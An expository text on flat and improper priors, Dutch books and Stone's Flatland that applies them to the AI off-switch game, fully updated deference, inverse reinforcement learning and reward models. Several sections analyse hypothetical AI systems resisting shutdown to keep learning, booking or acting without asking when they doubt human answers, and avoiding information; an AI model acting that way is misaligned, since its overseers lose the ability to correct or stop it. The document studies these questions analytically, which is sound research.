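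Robert also discusses the philosopher Jan Sprenger's proposal to ask how much accuracy one would lose by treating δ as 0. For this measurement, the Kullback–Leibler loss in predicting a new reading is δ²/2. Its posterior average is 4.9 at τ = 10 and 5.0 at τ = 1,000 or under a flat prior. This approach suits an evaluator who cares whether the AI is close enough to the target, though someone still has to decide how large a loss is acceptable.

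Robert's analysis of the widening prior supports the existing ban on using improper priors to test exact values, but he concludes by disputing that the paradox requires a ban. The two positions are compatible if the ban applies only to Bayes factors.

### Odds on the sign of a deviation

The flat prior's arbitrary constant does not affect a test of whether δ is positive or negative, because both hypotheses share that prior. But *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019) objects to the resulting odds. After a reading one standard error above zero, the flat prior gives an 84% probability that δ is positive, so someone using it should offer odds of about 5 to 1 on a result that is indistinguishable from noise. This objection is reasonable when large deviations are rare. For the same reading, a normal prior with τ = 1 gives 76%, or odds of about 3 to 1.

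Someone who knows that deviations are usually small can therefore profit from the 5-to-1 odds. A way to profit without knowing anything about δ would be more damaging.

Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some ‘objective’ priors* (2004), describe a game that makes this precise. A master of ceremonies chooses the unknown θ by any method, generates the data *x* from it, and shows *x* to a statistician and a gambler. The statistician posts odds based on a posterior for θ and must accept bets on either side. The gambler has a *Dutch book* if some betting system gives an expected profit above a fixed positive amount for every θ. In Bruno de Finetti's original argument, the bookmaker lost on every possible outcome. Here the gambler can lose a round, but over many rounds the statistician is practically certain to lose overall. Eaton and Freedman remark that few statisticians place bets when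 analysing data, so the game's practical importance isn't obvious. At the least, a Dutch book shows that the statistician's probabilities are wrong on average, whatever the value of θ.

### Stone's Flatland

Stone's 1976 example fits this game. Someone rolls a four-sided die many times, and each roll gives a step north, south, east or west. The step is added to the path unless it is opposite to the path's last step, in which case it erases that step. Only immediate reversals cancel, so north, east, south, west is a path of length four. The statistician doesn't see the resulting path θ. After one more roll under the same rule, the statistician sees the new path *x* and must guess whether that roll lengthened or shortened the path.

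For any non-empty starting path, three of the four faces lengthen the path, so the probability of lengthening is 3/4. (An empty path always gets longer.) Suppose the final path is north, east. The starting path was either north, followed by a roll of east, or one of three longer paths (north, east, north; north, east, east; or north, east, south) whose last step was erased. Each of these four starting paths gives the observed path with probability 1/4, so a flat prior over paths makes them equally likely. Only one involves lengthening, so the posterior probability of lengthening is 1/4. The same count applies to every non-empty final path.

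After each game, the statistician should be willing to sell, for 25p, a ticket that pays £1 if the last roll lengthened the path. The gambler always buys one. Whatever the starting path was, the ticket wins at least three-quarters of the time, so the gambler makes an average profit of at least 50p per game.

Xi'an's blog post *the Flatland paradox* plays down the conflict between 3/4 and 1/4 because a flat prior gives no joint probability distribution for θ and *x*. This explains how correct-looking calculations can give both numbers, but it doesn't protect the statistician from losing money to the gambler, whose profit depends only on the probability of lengthening for each starting path.

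A cut-off on the length restores an ordinary distribution. Suppose all paths of length up to *M* are equally likely. The number of paths triples with each extra step, so about two-thirds of them have length exactly *M*. Druilhet calculates that the final path has length *M* or *M* + 1 about two-thirds of the time. In those cases the last roll must have lengthened the path, because otherwise the starting path would have been longer than the cut-off allows. In nearly all the remaining cases, the probability that the last roll lengthened the path is still 1/4. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 3/4, as it should be. The flat prior's answer is wrong for about two-thirds of the expected data whether *M* is 10 or 10 million, so it does not approximate the answer from a wide cut-off.

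The cut-off also doesn't help much if the statistician chose it only for safety. At the new prices, the gambler loses an average of 6p when the starting path is within one step of the cut-off and still gains 50p or more when it is shorter. The bets are fair overall only because 8/9 of the permitted paths are within one step of the cut-off. A statistician who sets *M* at several million, but expects a length of no more than a few hundred thousand, will lose about as much as one with no cut-off.

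Druilhet uses a similar case to argue that the problem is the prior's flatness over paths, not its infinite total. The flat prior looks uninformative about paths but is highly informative about their length. Given a final path of length *k*, it gives starting lengths of *k* + 1 nine times the total weight of *k* − 1. The die favours lengthening by 3 to 1, and the factor of 9 turns this into 3 to 1 against. He proposes a prior that is flat on length, with the weight for each length divided equally among its paths. This prior is also improper, but it gives a posterior probability of 3/4 for final paths of length two or more. It still works if lengths are capped, since with a limit of 1,000 only about 0.2% of its weight is within one step of the limit. Xi'an would put the prior on the number of rolls, which has a similar effect because the path grows by half a step per roll on average.

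Druilhet's prior removes the problem, but it is harder to defend as a representation of ignorance. The original flat prior is the right Haar prior for Flatland, so it is the natural choice on grounds of symmetry, although the symmetry group is not amenable. Druilhet's prior is instead flat on path length, which is measured from the empty path, so it treats that path as special. Druilhet accepts this and concludes that no automatic method of choosing a prior represents a lack of information.

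### Which improper priors are open to a Dutch book

Eaton and Freedman prove that a Dutch book exists exactly when the posterior is strongly inconsistent. The argument from strong inconsistency to a Dutch book generalises the Flatland bet. A strongly inconsistent posterior allows a ticket that is worth at least £β on average for every θ, but that the statistician values at no more than £α for every *x*, where α is less than β. The gambler buys the ticket and expects to gain at least £(β − α). Conversely, if a Dutch book exists, the gambler's winning system has a positive average payoff for every θ, but the statistician values it at zero for every *x* because each bet is at the statistician's own odds.

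Heath and Sudderth (1976, published 1978) prove a more general result in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*. A posterior is safe from a Dutch book if and only if it follows from some finitely additive prior, which can be uniform over the whole line. The flat prior on a normal mean passes this test. So although the 5-to-1 odds on the sign of δ may be unwise, no gambler can profit from them for every δ.

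A flat prior on a scale parameter θ can lead to bets that lose money on average. In Heath and Sudderth's example, *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between θ/2 and 3θ/2, so it exceeds θ half the time. But under the flat prior, the posterior probability that *x* exceeds θ is 0.37 for every *x*. A gambler who buys a ticket for 37p that pays £1 if *x* exceeds θ therefore gains 13p on average. The prior 1/θ gives the correct probability of 0.5.

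The error also affects decisions that involve no betting. Suppose the loss from an estimate is its distance from θ divided by the estimate. The best estimate under the flat prior is 1.33*x*, with an average loss of 0.284 for every θ. The best estimate under the prior 1/θ is 1.15*x*, which has a lower average loss of 0.268 for every θ.

A prior can be safe from a Dutch book and still produce the Marginalization Paradox. Heath and Sudderth show that the posterior for a normal mean and standard deviation under the standard prior *dμ dσ*/σ is safe from a Dutch book, yet this prior produces the paradox for μ/σ. The prior *dμ dσ*/σ² removes that paradox but exposes its user to a Dutch book, because its intervals for μ are too narrow. After two readings, a gambler who buys a ticket for 5p that pays £1 if the mean is outside the 95% interval gains about 15p on average, whatever μ and σ are.

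Even a widely recommended prior can fail when each observation consists of several measurements. Eaton and Freedman consider observations of *p* normally distributed measurements with mean 0 and unknown variances and correlations. The statistician uses the improper prior given by Jeffreys's general rule to predict the next observation after seeing *n* of them. Dividing the next value of the first measurement by the square root of the sum of its squared earlier values gives a ratio. Multiplied by √*n*, this ratio has a *t* distribution with *n* degrees of freedom, whatever the variances and correlations are. Jeffreys's prior implies instead that the ratio multiplied by √(*n* − *p* + 1) has a *t* distribution with *n* − *p* + 1 degrees of freedom.

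With two measurements and three earlier observations, the ratio exceeds 1 in absolute value 18% of the time, while the statistician's probability is 29%. With five measurements and six earlier observations, the figures are 5% and 29%. The gambler bets against large ratios at the statistician's odds and gains an average of 11p on a £1 ticket in the first case and 24p in the second. A statistician who recorded only the first measurement, and applied Jeffreys's rule to its variance alone, would give the correct 5% in the second case.

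## An AI unsure of human preferences: the off-switch game

The bets in Flatland and the other examples took place after some data had arrived, so there was always a posterior to bet on. But an AI may have only a prior over what a human wants when it has to decide whether to ask for permission. The standard model of this decision is the off-switch game. With a proper prior, the AI's expected gain from asking is easy to calculate. With a flat prior, the gain has no definite value, and a sequence of ever wider proper priors can bring it close to any positive number, depending on the sequence.

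### Acting, asking and switching off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The AI is considering a single action, which would give the human an unknown utility *U*. It can act at once, for a payoff of *U*; switch itself off, for a payoff of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

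In the basic game the human knows *U* and approves only if it is positive, so asking pays *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise. The *deference incentive* is what the AI expects to gain by asking, compared with its best choice without asking:

$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],\,0).$$

Let *G* be the expected gain from acting, counting harmful outcomes as 0, and let *H* be the expected harm, counting beneficial outcomes as 0. Then *E*[*U*] = *G* − *H*. If *G* is larger than *H*, the best alternative to asking is to act, and asking improves on it by *G* − (*G* − *H*) = *H*. If *H* is larger, the best alternative is to switch off, and asking improves on that by *G*. So

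$$\Delta = \min(G, H).$$

If an AI would otherwise act, the value of asking first is therefore the expected harm that a veto would prevent. This value is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI assigns some probability to both benefit and harm.

This depends on the human's answer being informative about *U*. If the human approved at random with probability *p*, asking would be worth *pE*[*U*], which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to a lightning strike to explain why an earlier model of shutdown, by Soares and colleagues, could at best make an AI indifferent to its off switch.

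*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and its prior for her utility is uniform from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and her average utility in those cases is 30, so asking has an expected utility of 18. Rob's incentive to ask is 18 − 10 = 8, which equals the 0.4 chance of harm times the average harm of 20. If the prior runs from −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking 40.5. Rob still prefers to ask, but would not do so if interrupting Alice reduced utility by more than 0.5.

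For a normal prior with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let *m* = |μ|/σ and let *Z* be a standard normal variable. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/2} - |\mu|\,P(Z>m).$$

The incentive is about 0.4σ when the mean is 0. If σ is 10, the incentive is 4.0 when the mean is 0, 0.83 when the mean is 10 and 0.08 when the mean is 20. A wider prior raises the incentive, and a mean further from zero in either direction lowers it.

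### Why complete uncertainty makes the AI useless

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that complete uncertainty about the human's utility would provide "the largest margin of safety", but that an AI with no idea what the human wants cannot do anything useful. This limits how wide a prior a designer should want, even if wider priors make an AI more willing to ask.

The second half of the remark is not obvious from the basic game, where an AI that always asks gets the best possible result. The loss appears once the AI has to choose what to propose. Suppose the AI can propose only one of several actions, whose utilities are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An AI that knows nothing picks one at random, which yields an average utility of 0.40 given the human's veto. An AI that knew the utilities would propose the best action, which yields an average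 of 0.68 with two actions and 1.54 with ten. The veto prevents harm in either case, but it doesn't reveal the better action the AI failed to propose.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when they simulate a designer who programs an AI for an unknown customer. The customer can give a noisy indication of what she wants, and the designer can make the AI more deferential by having it treat that indication as noisier than it is. The customer does best when the AI's uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian posterior. More uncertainty than that strengthens the AI's incentive to ask but lowers her expected utility, and the loss grows faster when the AI has more options. They conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately. On this view, a prior wider than the designer's own uncertainty needs some other justification.

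### One flat prior, three different incentives

A designer who really has no idea what people want might reply that a flat prior over *U* is the accurate one. But the flat prior does not determine whether the AI should ask. Consider three uniform priors, all with the same lower end −*M*, but with upper ends of *M*, *M*² and *M*³. As *M* grows, each covers the whole line with constant density, so in the sense of convergence described earlier all three approach the same flat prior. For an upper end *T* no smaller than *M*, the incentive is the expected harm,

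$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M+T}\int_{-M}^{0}(-u)\,du = \frac{M^2}{2(M+T)}.$$

| Range of the uniform prior | *M* = 10 | *M* = 100 | *M* = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −*M* to *M* | 2.5 | 25 | 250 | infinity |
| −*M* to *M*² | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.4995 | 1/2 |
| −*M* to *M*³ | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0 |

Suppose interrupting the human reduces utility by 1 unit. The first AI asks whenever *M* is above 4, while the other two always act without asking. The incentive can have any positive limit, because it tends to 1/(2*k*) if the upper end is *kM*².

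The AIs behave differently because they assign different probabilities to the action doing harm. At *M* = 100 the probability is 1/2 for the first AI, about 1% for the second and 0.01% for the third. The second AI's 1% matters because the harm, when it occurs, averages 50. The common limit loses all this information, as it did for the normal priors that became flat while still assigning 84% probability to θ being positive.

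Using the flat prior directly doesn't settle the question. Both *G* and *H* are then an infinite integral divided by an infinite total weight, so neither has a value. Skipping the division and calling the incentive infinite because both integrals are infinite would amount to choosing the first sequence over the others without giving a reason.

The prior proportional to 1/|*U*| on each side of zero, which respects a change of unit, has the same problem. If |*U*| is restricted to between 1/*M* and *M* on both sides, the incentive goes to infinity as *M* grows. If the positive side extends to *e*^*M* instead, the incentive tends to 1, and if to *e*^(*M*²), it tends to 0. The ranges have to be more lopsided than before because this prior gives less weight to large utilities, but the designer still has to choose them.

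The stricter tests of an improper prior do not help either. For a measurement of *U* with normal error, all three uniform sequences meet the criterion of Berger, Bernardo and Sun. But that criterion compares posteriors, and whether to ask before seeing any data depends on the prior alone, so the three priors can still disagree about it.

### What one measurement changes

Each AI now receives one measurement *x* of *U*, perhaps from a survey, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. If *x* = 2, all three posteriors are almost exactly normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, even at *M* = 10. The formula above then gives each AI an incentive of about 0.008. The formal posterior from the flat prior gives the same figure, so the improper prior is a good shortcut after a single measurement.

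The measurement also greatly reduces the incentive to ask. The incentive is largest at a reading of 0, where it is only 0.40. If asking itself lowers utility by 1, the AI with the symmetric prior would ask before measuring but not after any reading.

Before measuring, this AI has an incentive of *M*/4 to ask, and it expects the measurement to reduce that incentive to about 1/(4*M*) on average. At *M* = 100, the incentive falls from 25 to an average of 0.0025, and only about 2% of the expected readings leave it above 0.01. This is because an AI that thinks *U* could be anything between −100 and 100 expects a reading dozens of standard errors from zero, which would leave no doubt about the sign of *U*. Widening the prior therefore makes the AI more willing to ask before it measures but less willing, on average, afterward.

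### Whether deference survives learning

Critics of the off-switch game call a more general version of this worry the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records an exchange about it between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that the game leaves out an option available to an AI unsure of human values. The AI can resist being switched off, keep learning from people until there is little left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. If the AI expects this to turn out better by its own standards than being switched off, its present uncertainty gives it no reason to allow the shutdown.

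The blog post's example is an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. A human can remove that uncertainty by answering one question, after which the AI has no use for humans. Russell objects that the example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything people actually want. In his proposal, the AI starts from "some weak prior" and gradually converges, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. He argues that even if the prior excluded the true utility function, people would still do very well under one that differed from it by 0.1%. He also treats "keep observing" as an action like any other, so if it might do harm, for instance by using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the AI has a reason to ask about that too.

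Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He believes that by then, any learning rule anyone can currently write down would have settled on an average far from human values. The post's author thinks the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected.

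A weak prior solves only part of this problem. In the measurement example, suppose the AI has a flat prior on *U* and takes four readings that average 2. Its incentive to ask falls to about 0.000004, which is appropriate if its model of the readings is right, because the action is then almost certainly good. But suppose every reading is 3 units too high, perhaps because people exaggerate in surveys, and the AI's model doesn't allow for this. The true utility is then about −1, and asking would avoid a loss of about 1 unit. The flat prior did not exclude −1. The error is in the likelihood, so a vaguer prior would not correct it.

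Russell's side can reply that the AI should also be unsure about the bias. If the AI gives the bias a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, its incentive to defer after one reading of 2 is about 0.51 instead of 0.008. Further readings share the same bias, so if they continue to average 2, the incentive never falls below 0.45. An AI that allows for a persistent error in its evidence can therefore keep deferring to a human who knows *U*.

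But somebody has to choose the bias's standard deviation of 3. If *U* and the bias both have flat priors, the readings determine only their sum, and the weight on *U* remains flat after any amount of data. With proper priors, the answer still depends on how they widen. If the standard deviations of both priors equal τ, the incentive after a reading of 2 grows roughly as 0.28τ, but if only the prior on *U* widens, it stays near 0.51. So Yudkowsky is right that uncertainty about values doesn't guarantee deference after learning. The calculation doesn't support his stronger claim that every learning rule now available ends far from human values, because that depends on how people's behaviour reflects what they want.

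The human's private knowledge matters as much as the AI's uncertainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model so that the human and the AI may each see only part of the situation. An AI that observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer. The paper also shows that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can unexpectedly weaken the incentive to defer.

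### Humans who give the wrong answer

So far the human has always approved the right actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the human approve with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random answers. This human rarely makes a serious mistake, because most errors occur when *U* is close to zero. But an AI that is confident enough about *U* and doubtful enough about the human will not ask. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

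Errors of this kind leave the three limits above unchanged. For the uniform priors, they reduce the incentive by about 1.64β²/(*M* + *T*), which goes to zero as the range grows. The AI whose range has an upper end of *M*² still has an incentive close to 1/2.

Neth considers errors that don't become rarer as the stakes rise. Alice's answer is misleading with a fixed probability ε, for example because Rob mishears her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Asking is then worth (1 − ε)*G* − ε*H*. Comparing this with *G* − *H*, the value of acting, shows that asking is better only if

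$$\varepsilon < \frac{H}{G+H}.$$

With the prior from −10 to 90, *G* is 40.5 and *H* is 0.5, so Rob books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%, the figure Neth gives. With Russell's original range of −40 to 60, the threshold is 31%.

Neth uses the example to separate deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, a "no" from Alice makes it about 84% likely that she dislikes the hotel. Booking still has an expected utility of about 2.8, because she would lose little if she dislikes it and gain a lot if she likes it. So Rob would be willing to hear her answer, but would book the hotel either way. In the game, waiting for her answer also commits Rob to obeying it, and Rob refuses that commitment.

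People make mistakes, and Neth accepts that Rob's refusal looks sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard.

A flat prior doesn't avoid that task, because it doesn't fix the threshold either. At *M* = 10, the AI whose range is −*M* to *M* tolerates an error rate of up to 50%. The AI with an upper end of *M*² tolerates 1%, and the one with *M*³ tolerates 0.01%. As *M* grows, the first threshold stays at 50% and the other two go to zero. At *M* = 100 and an error rate of 1%, the second AI expects to lose about 49 units by asking, because a mistaken veto could forfeit a benefit of up to 10,000.

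*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) asks whether designers could use what they know about human utility to build priors that inherently favour deferring. The symmetric range favours deferring as strongly as one wants, but it does so by treating a harm of any size as exactly as likely as a benefit of the same size. That may be a wise assumption to give an AI, but it is still a substantive assumption about the AI's proposals. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the AI's willingness to ask comes from learned rewards instead of built-in uncertainty about the human's utility.

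Neth's objection matters more in practice if misleading answers are common. He allows that an AI might defer in most cases, but thinks such answers are widespread and that even one failure to defer could matter. He borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An AI confident in the plan and slightly doubtful of people's answers might carry it out without asking.

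### When an AI would pay to avoid information

Neth's other objection is that an AI might not want to learn what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the case for asking to a theorem I. J. Good published in 1967. Good showed that someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

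Both conditions can fail. A decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour avoiding information, because the evidence might mislead, and so can rules for agents with imprecise probabilities. Even an expected utility maximiser may refuse free information if it is unsure that it will update correctly, as Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information*. He argues that an advanced AI should have such doubts, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction.

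This objection is weaker if the human's veto takes effect automatically, because the AI then doesn't have to update on the answer or choose anything afterwards. Neth notes that information aversion threatens deference when the AI can decide again after hearing the human, but that the threat comes from misleading answers if the AI is bound by what it hears.

Improper priors can also make Good's theorem fail. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld show in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) that free information can have negative value for someone whose probabilities are only finitely additive. Someone who treats a flat prior as a genuine state of belief has probabilities of this kind. Neth mentions in a footnote that Good's theorem can fail without countable additivity, citing earlier work by the same three authors, but he doesn't discuss improper priors.

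The count example from the first section can become such a case. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to set up a service for someone who would use it θ times a day. Each daily use is worth 1 unit to her and setting it up subtracts 1.5, so *U* = θ − 1.5. The AI's prior for θ is proportional to θ*e*^(−θ) and has a mean of 2. The AI can read a log of how many times she used the service during an earlier trial, but it doesn't know the trial's length in days, λ, and gives λ a flat prior.

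Before reading the log, the AI expects a utility of 0.5 from setting up the service, so it would do so. As before, reading the log lowers its estimate of θ to 1, whatever the count is. The expected utility of setting up the service is then −0.5, so the AI does nothing. Because the AI can predict this, it expects to lose 0.5 by reading the log and would give up as much as 0.5 in utility to avoid reading it. With the prior 1/λ, any count above zero leaves the AI's beliefs about θ unchanged, so reading the log has zero value. With a proper prior on λ, Good's theorem applies and reading the log cannot have negative value.

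The human's answer in the off-switch game doesn't cause this problem if the utilities are bounded. The answer has only two possible values, approval and veto, so finite additivity is enough to make the AI's prior expectation the weighted average of its expectations after each. The log can cause the problem because its count has infinitely many possible values, and each of them can push the AI's estimate in the same direction.

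## Learning values from observed choices

In the off-switch game, the AI could take a numerical reading of a person's utility. More often, an AI can only observe people's choices, such as which route they take or which of two answers they prefer. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for this, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. A flat prior works less well with choices than with readings. It gives no posterior for a person whose choices are perfectly consistent, and the wide proper priors that approximate it make one preference nearly certain after a single choice.

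### From actions to a posterior over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), put a prior on the rewards instead of looking for a single best answer. They observe an "expert" who moves between a finite number of states, each with an unknown reward *R*(*s*). Actions lead to new states with known probabilities, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is less than 1. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total discounted reward that the expert can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is

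$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

This is the *Boltzmann choice model*, in which the expert is more likely to choose better options but can make mistakes. The number α measures how sharply the expert distinguishes between options. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The fallible human in the off-switch game followed the same rule, with β equal to 1/α.

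Ramachandran and Amir propose a uniform prior from −*R*max to *R*max in each state for someone "completely agnostic" about the rewards. They add that if one doesn't want to specify *R*max, "we can try the improper prior" that gives every reward vector equal weight, but they don't develop the suggestion. Their proof that their algorithm samples efficiently from the posterior uses the bounded prior, and they describe the prior in their main experiments only as uniform.

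The improper version can't work as written because its posterior can't be normalized. Adding a constant *c* to the reward in every state raises every *Q*\* by *c*/(1 − γ), which leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along an infinite line of reward vectors, and its integral under the flat prior is infinite whatever the expert does.

Fixing one state's reward at zero removes this problem but leaves another. Suppose that some reward vector makes all the observed actions optimal, and that they stay optimal if the rewards change slightly. They are then also optimal for every positive multiple of those rewards, so the reward vectors that make them optimal fill a cone of infinite volume. Everywhere in the cone, each observed action has a probability of at least 1 divided by the number of available actions. The integral of the likelihood under a flat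 prior is therefore infinite again, so a posterior can exist only if the expert makes mistakes.

### One choice between two options

The simplest case has only two options, *A* and *B*. Let *d* be the utility of *A* minus that of *B*, in units that make α equal to 1. The person chooses *A* with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dp}{dd}=p(1-p).$$

A flat prior on *d* is therefore the same as a prior proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) on the choice probability, known as *Haldane's prior*. This prior earlier gave no posterior for the tea-drinking colleague until she had ordered both drinks. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, says it corresponds to "total ignorance".

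After *a* choices of *A* and *b* choices of *B*, the posterior density is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1)(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), so the posterior is Beta(*a*, *b*). Three choices of *A* and one of *B* give Beta(3, 1), with density 3*p*² and mean 0.75, which equals the observed proportion. The probability that the person prefers *A* (*p* > 1/2) is 7/8.

Three choices of *A* and none of *B* give a density proportional to *p*²/(1 − *p*), whose integral diverges near *p* = 1. The integral diverges because the likelihood of these choices rises towards 1 as *d* increases, while the flat prior gives infinite total weight to arbitrarily large values of *d*.

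A normal prior on *d* with mean 0 and a large standard deviation τ always gives a posterior. After one choice of *A*, the probability that the person really prefers *B* is

$$2\int_{-\infty}^{0}\frac{1}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-d^2/2\tau^2}\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}\,dd\;\approx\;\frac{2\log 2}{\tau\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\approx\;\frac{0.55}{\tau}.$$

The factor of 2 appears because *A* and *B* were equally likely before the choice. The approximation treats the prior as flat near zero, where nearly all of this integral comes from.

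| τ | Prior probability that she makes the same choice over 99% of the time | Probability that she prefers *B*, after one choice of *A* | Probability that her next choice is also *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.055 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.0055 | 0.992 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.00055 | 0.9992 |

Like the beta distributions that lead to Haldane's prior, the wide normal priors put nearly all their probability on the person hardly ever varying her choice, so a single choice is almost conclusive evidence of what she prefers. Suppose she chooses *A* 70% of the time. There is a 30% chance that her first choice is *B*, and an AI with τ = 100 would then be 99.4% sure that she prefers *B*. A single choice of *A* afterwards would bring it back to 50%, but the AI may have acted by then. If *A* is an action and *B* is doing nothing, the AI's deference incentive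 falls from about 40 to 0.007 if her first choice is *A*.

After three choices of *A* and one of *B*, the flat prior gives nearly the same posterior as the prior with τ = 100. But under the τ = 100 prior, four choices have only a 1.5% chance of including both options. In the other 98.5% of cases, the flat prior gives no posterior. The flat-prior posterior is therefore a pointwise limit for mixed records but not a probability limit. Whelan makes a related point about Haldane's prior. As the limit of proper priors, it gives mixed records zero probability, and the probabilities of the two unanimous records depend on how one takes the limit.

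Priors on *p* itself give more moderate results. If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, one choice of *A* leaves a probability of 0.25 that the person prefers *B*. Jeffreys's general rule gives a density proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) and a probability of 0.18. Both priors are proper, but using either one requires a substantive assumption about people, that a typical difference in utility is about the same size as the noise in their choices.

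### Comparisons among many options

With more than two options, the usual model is Bradley–Terry, in which the choice between any two options depends on the difference between their utilities, as above. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in training large language models. People say which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, and the developer fits a *reward model*, a function that assigns a utility to each prompt and response.

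Only differences in utility affect the choices, so one has to fix the overall level of the utilities, for instance by setting one option's utility to zero. Whelan notes that a flat prior on the remaining utilities then gives a proper posterior under a condition that L. R. Ford identified in 1957. The condition is that a graph with an arrow from each option to every option that someone rejected in its favour is *strongly connected*, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any option to any other. Ford proved that the choices have a unique, finite set of best-fitting utilities exactly when this condition holds. He fixed the sum of the exponentials of the utilities, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) covers the case where one utility is fixed at zero.

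The reason is the same as with two options. If the graph is not strongly connected, one can split the options into two groups so that nobody chose an option from the second group over one from the first. Raising all the utilities in the first group by the same amount then never lowers the likelihood, so the total weight is infinite. If the graph is strongly connected, moving the utilities apart always raises the utility of some rejected option relative to an option chosen over it. The probability of that choice falls exponentially as the gap grows, so the total weight is finite.

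*Propriety of posterior distribution for dichotomous quantal response models* (Chen and Shao, 2001) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a proper posterior when responses are binary and the unknown coefficients have a uniform prior. *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors* (Speckman, Lee and Sun, 2009) does the same for a wide class of models in which people choose among several options by maximising a partly random utility.

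Whether a flat prior gives a proper posterior depends on the pattern of choices, not their number. If a person chooses *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A* once each, the posterior is proper. If she chooses *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *A* over *C* a thousand times each, it is improper, because she never chooses *C*. The same is true for anyone who always follows a fixed ranking, since they never choose their lowest-ranked option.

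Worse, the choices that satisfy the condition may be ones the model cannot represent. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of utilities can reproduce cyclic preferences like those in rock–paper–scissors. Suppose the person prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and chooses accordingly all hundred times she is offered each pair. The graph is strongly connected, and the posterior is concentrated around equal utilities for all three. The model therefore predicts that she will choose *B* over *A* about half the time, although she never does.

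Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, attributes these failures to the flat prior, even in non-Bayesian work. Fitting utilities by maximum likelihood in effect assumes a uniform improper prior, which puts nearly all its weight on arbitrarily large values. Newman instead uses a prior under which each competitor's chance of beating an average one is uniform between 0 and 1, which gives each utility a logistic distribution.

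Another way to extend a uniform prior on *p* is to spread the weight as evenly as the model permits over the choice probabilities for all pairs. Whelan derives this prior by maximising entropy. But adding a third option changes the prior for the first two, making it more likely that their utilities are close, even if nobody has compared either of them with the third. Whelan wants a prior that is proper, treats all options alike, treats winning and losing symmetrically, and doesn't change when one removes an option. He finds two families that qualify. Both make the utilities independent, one with normal distributions and the other with distributions from a class that includes Newman's logistic. Both also require the user to choose a width, which the flat prior was supposed to avoid.

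### A Bayesian audit of a language model

Reward models need utility to depend on features that responses share, because a prior on separate utilities is not enough. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparison graph consists of isolated pairs and is never strongly connected. Without shared features, these comparisons are not informative about other responses.

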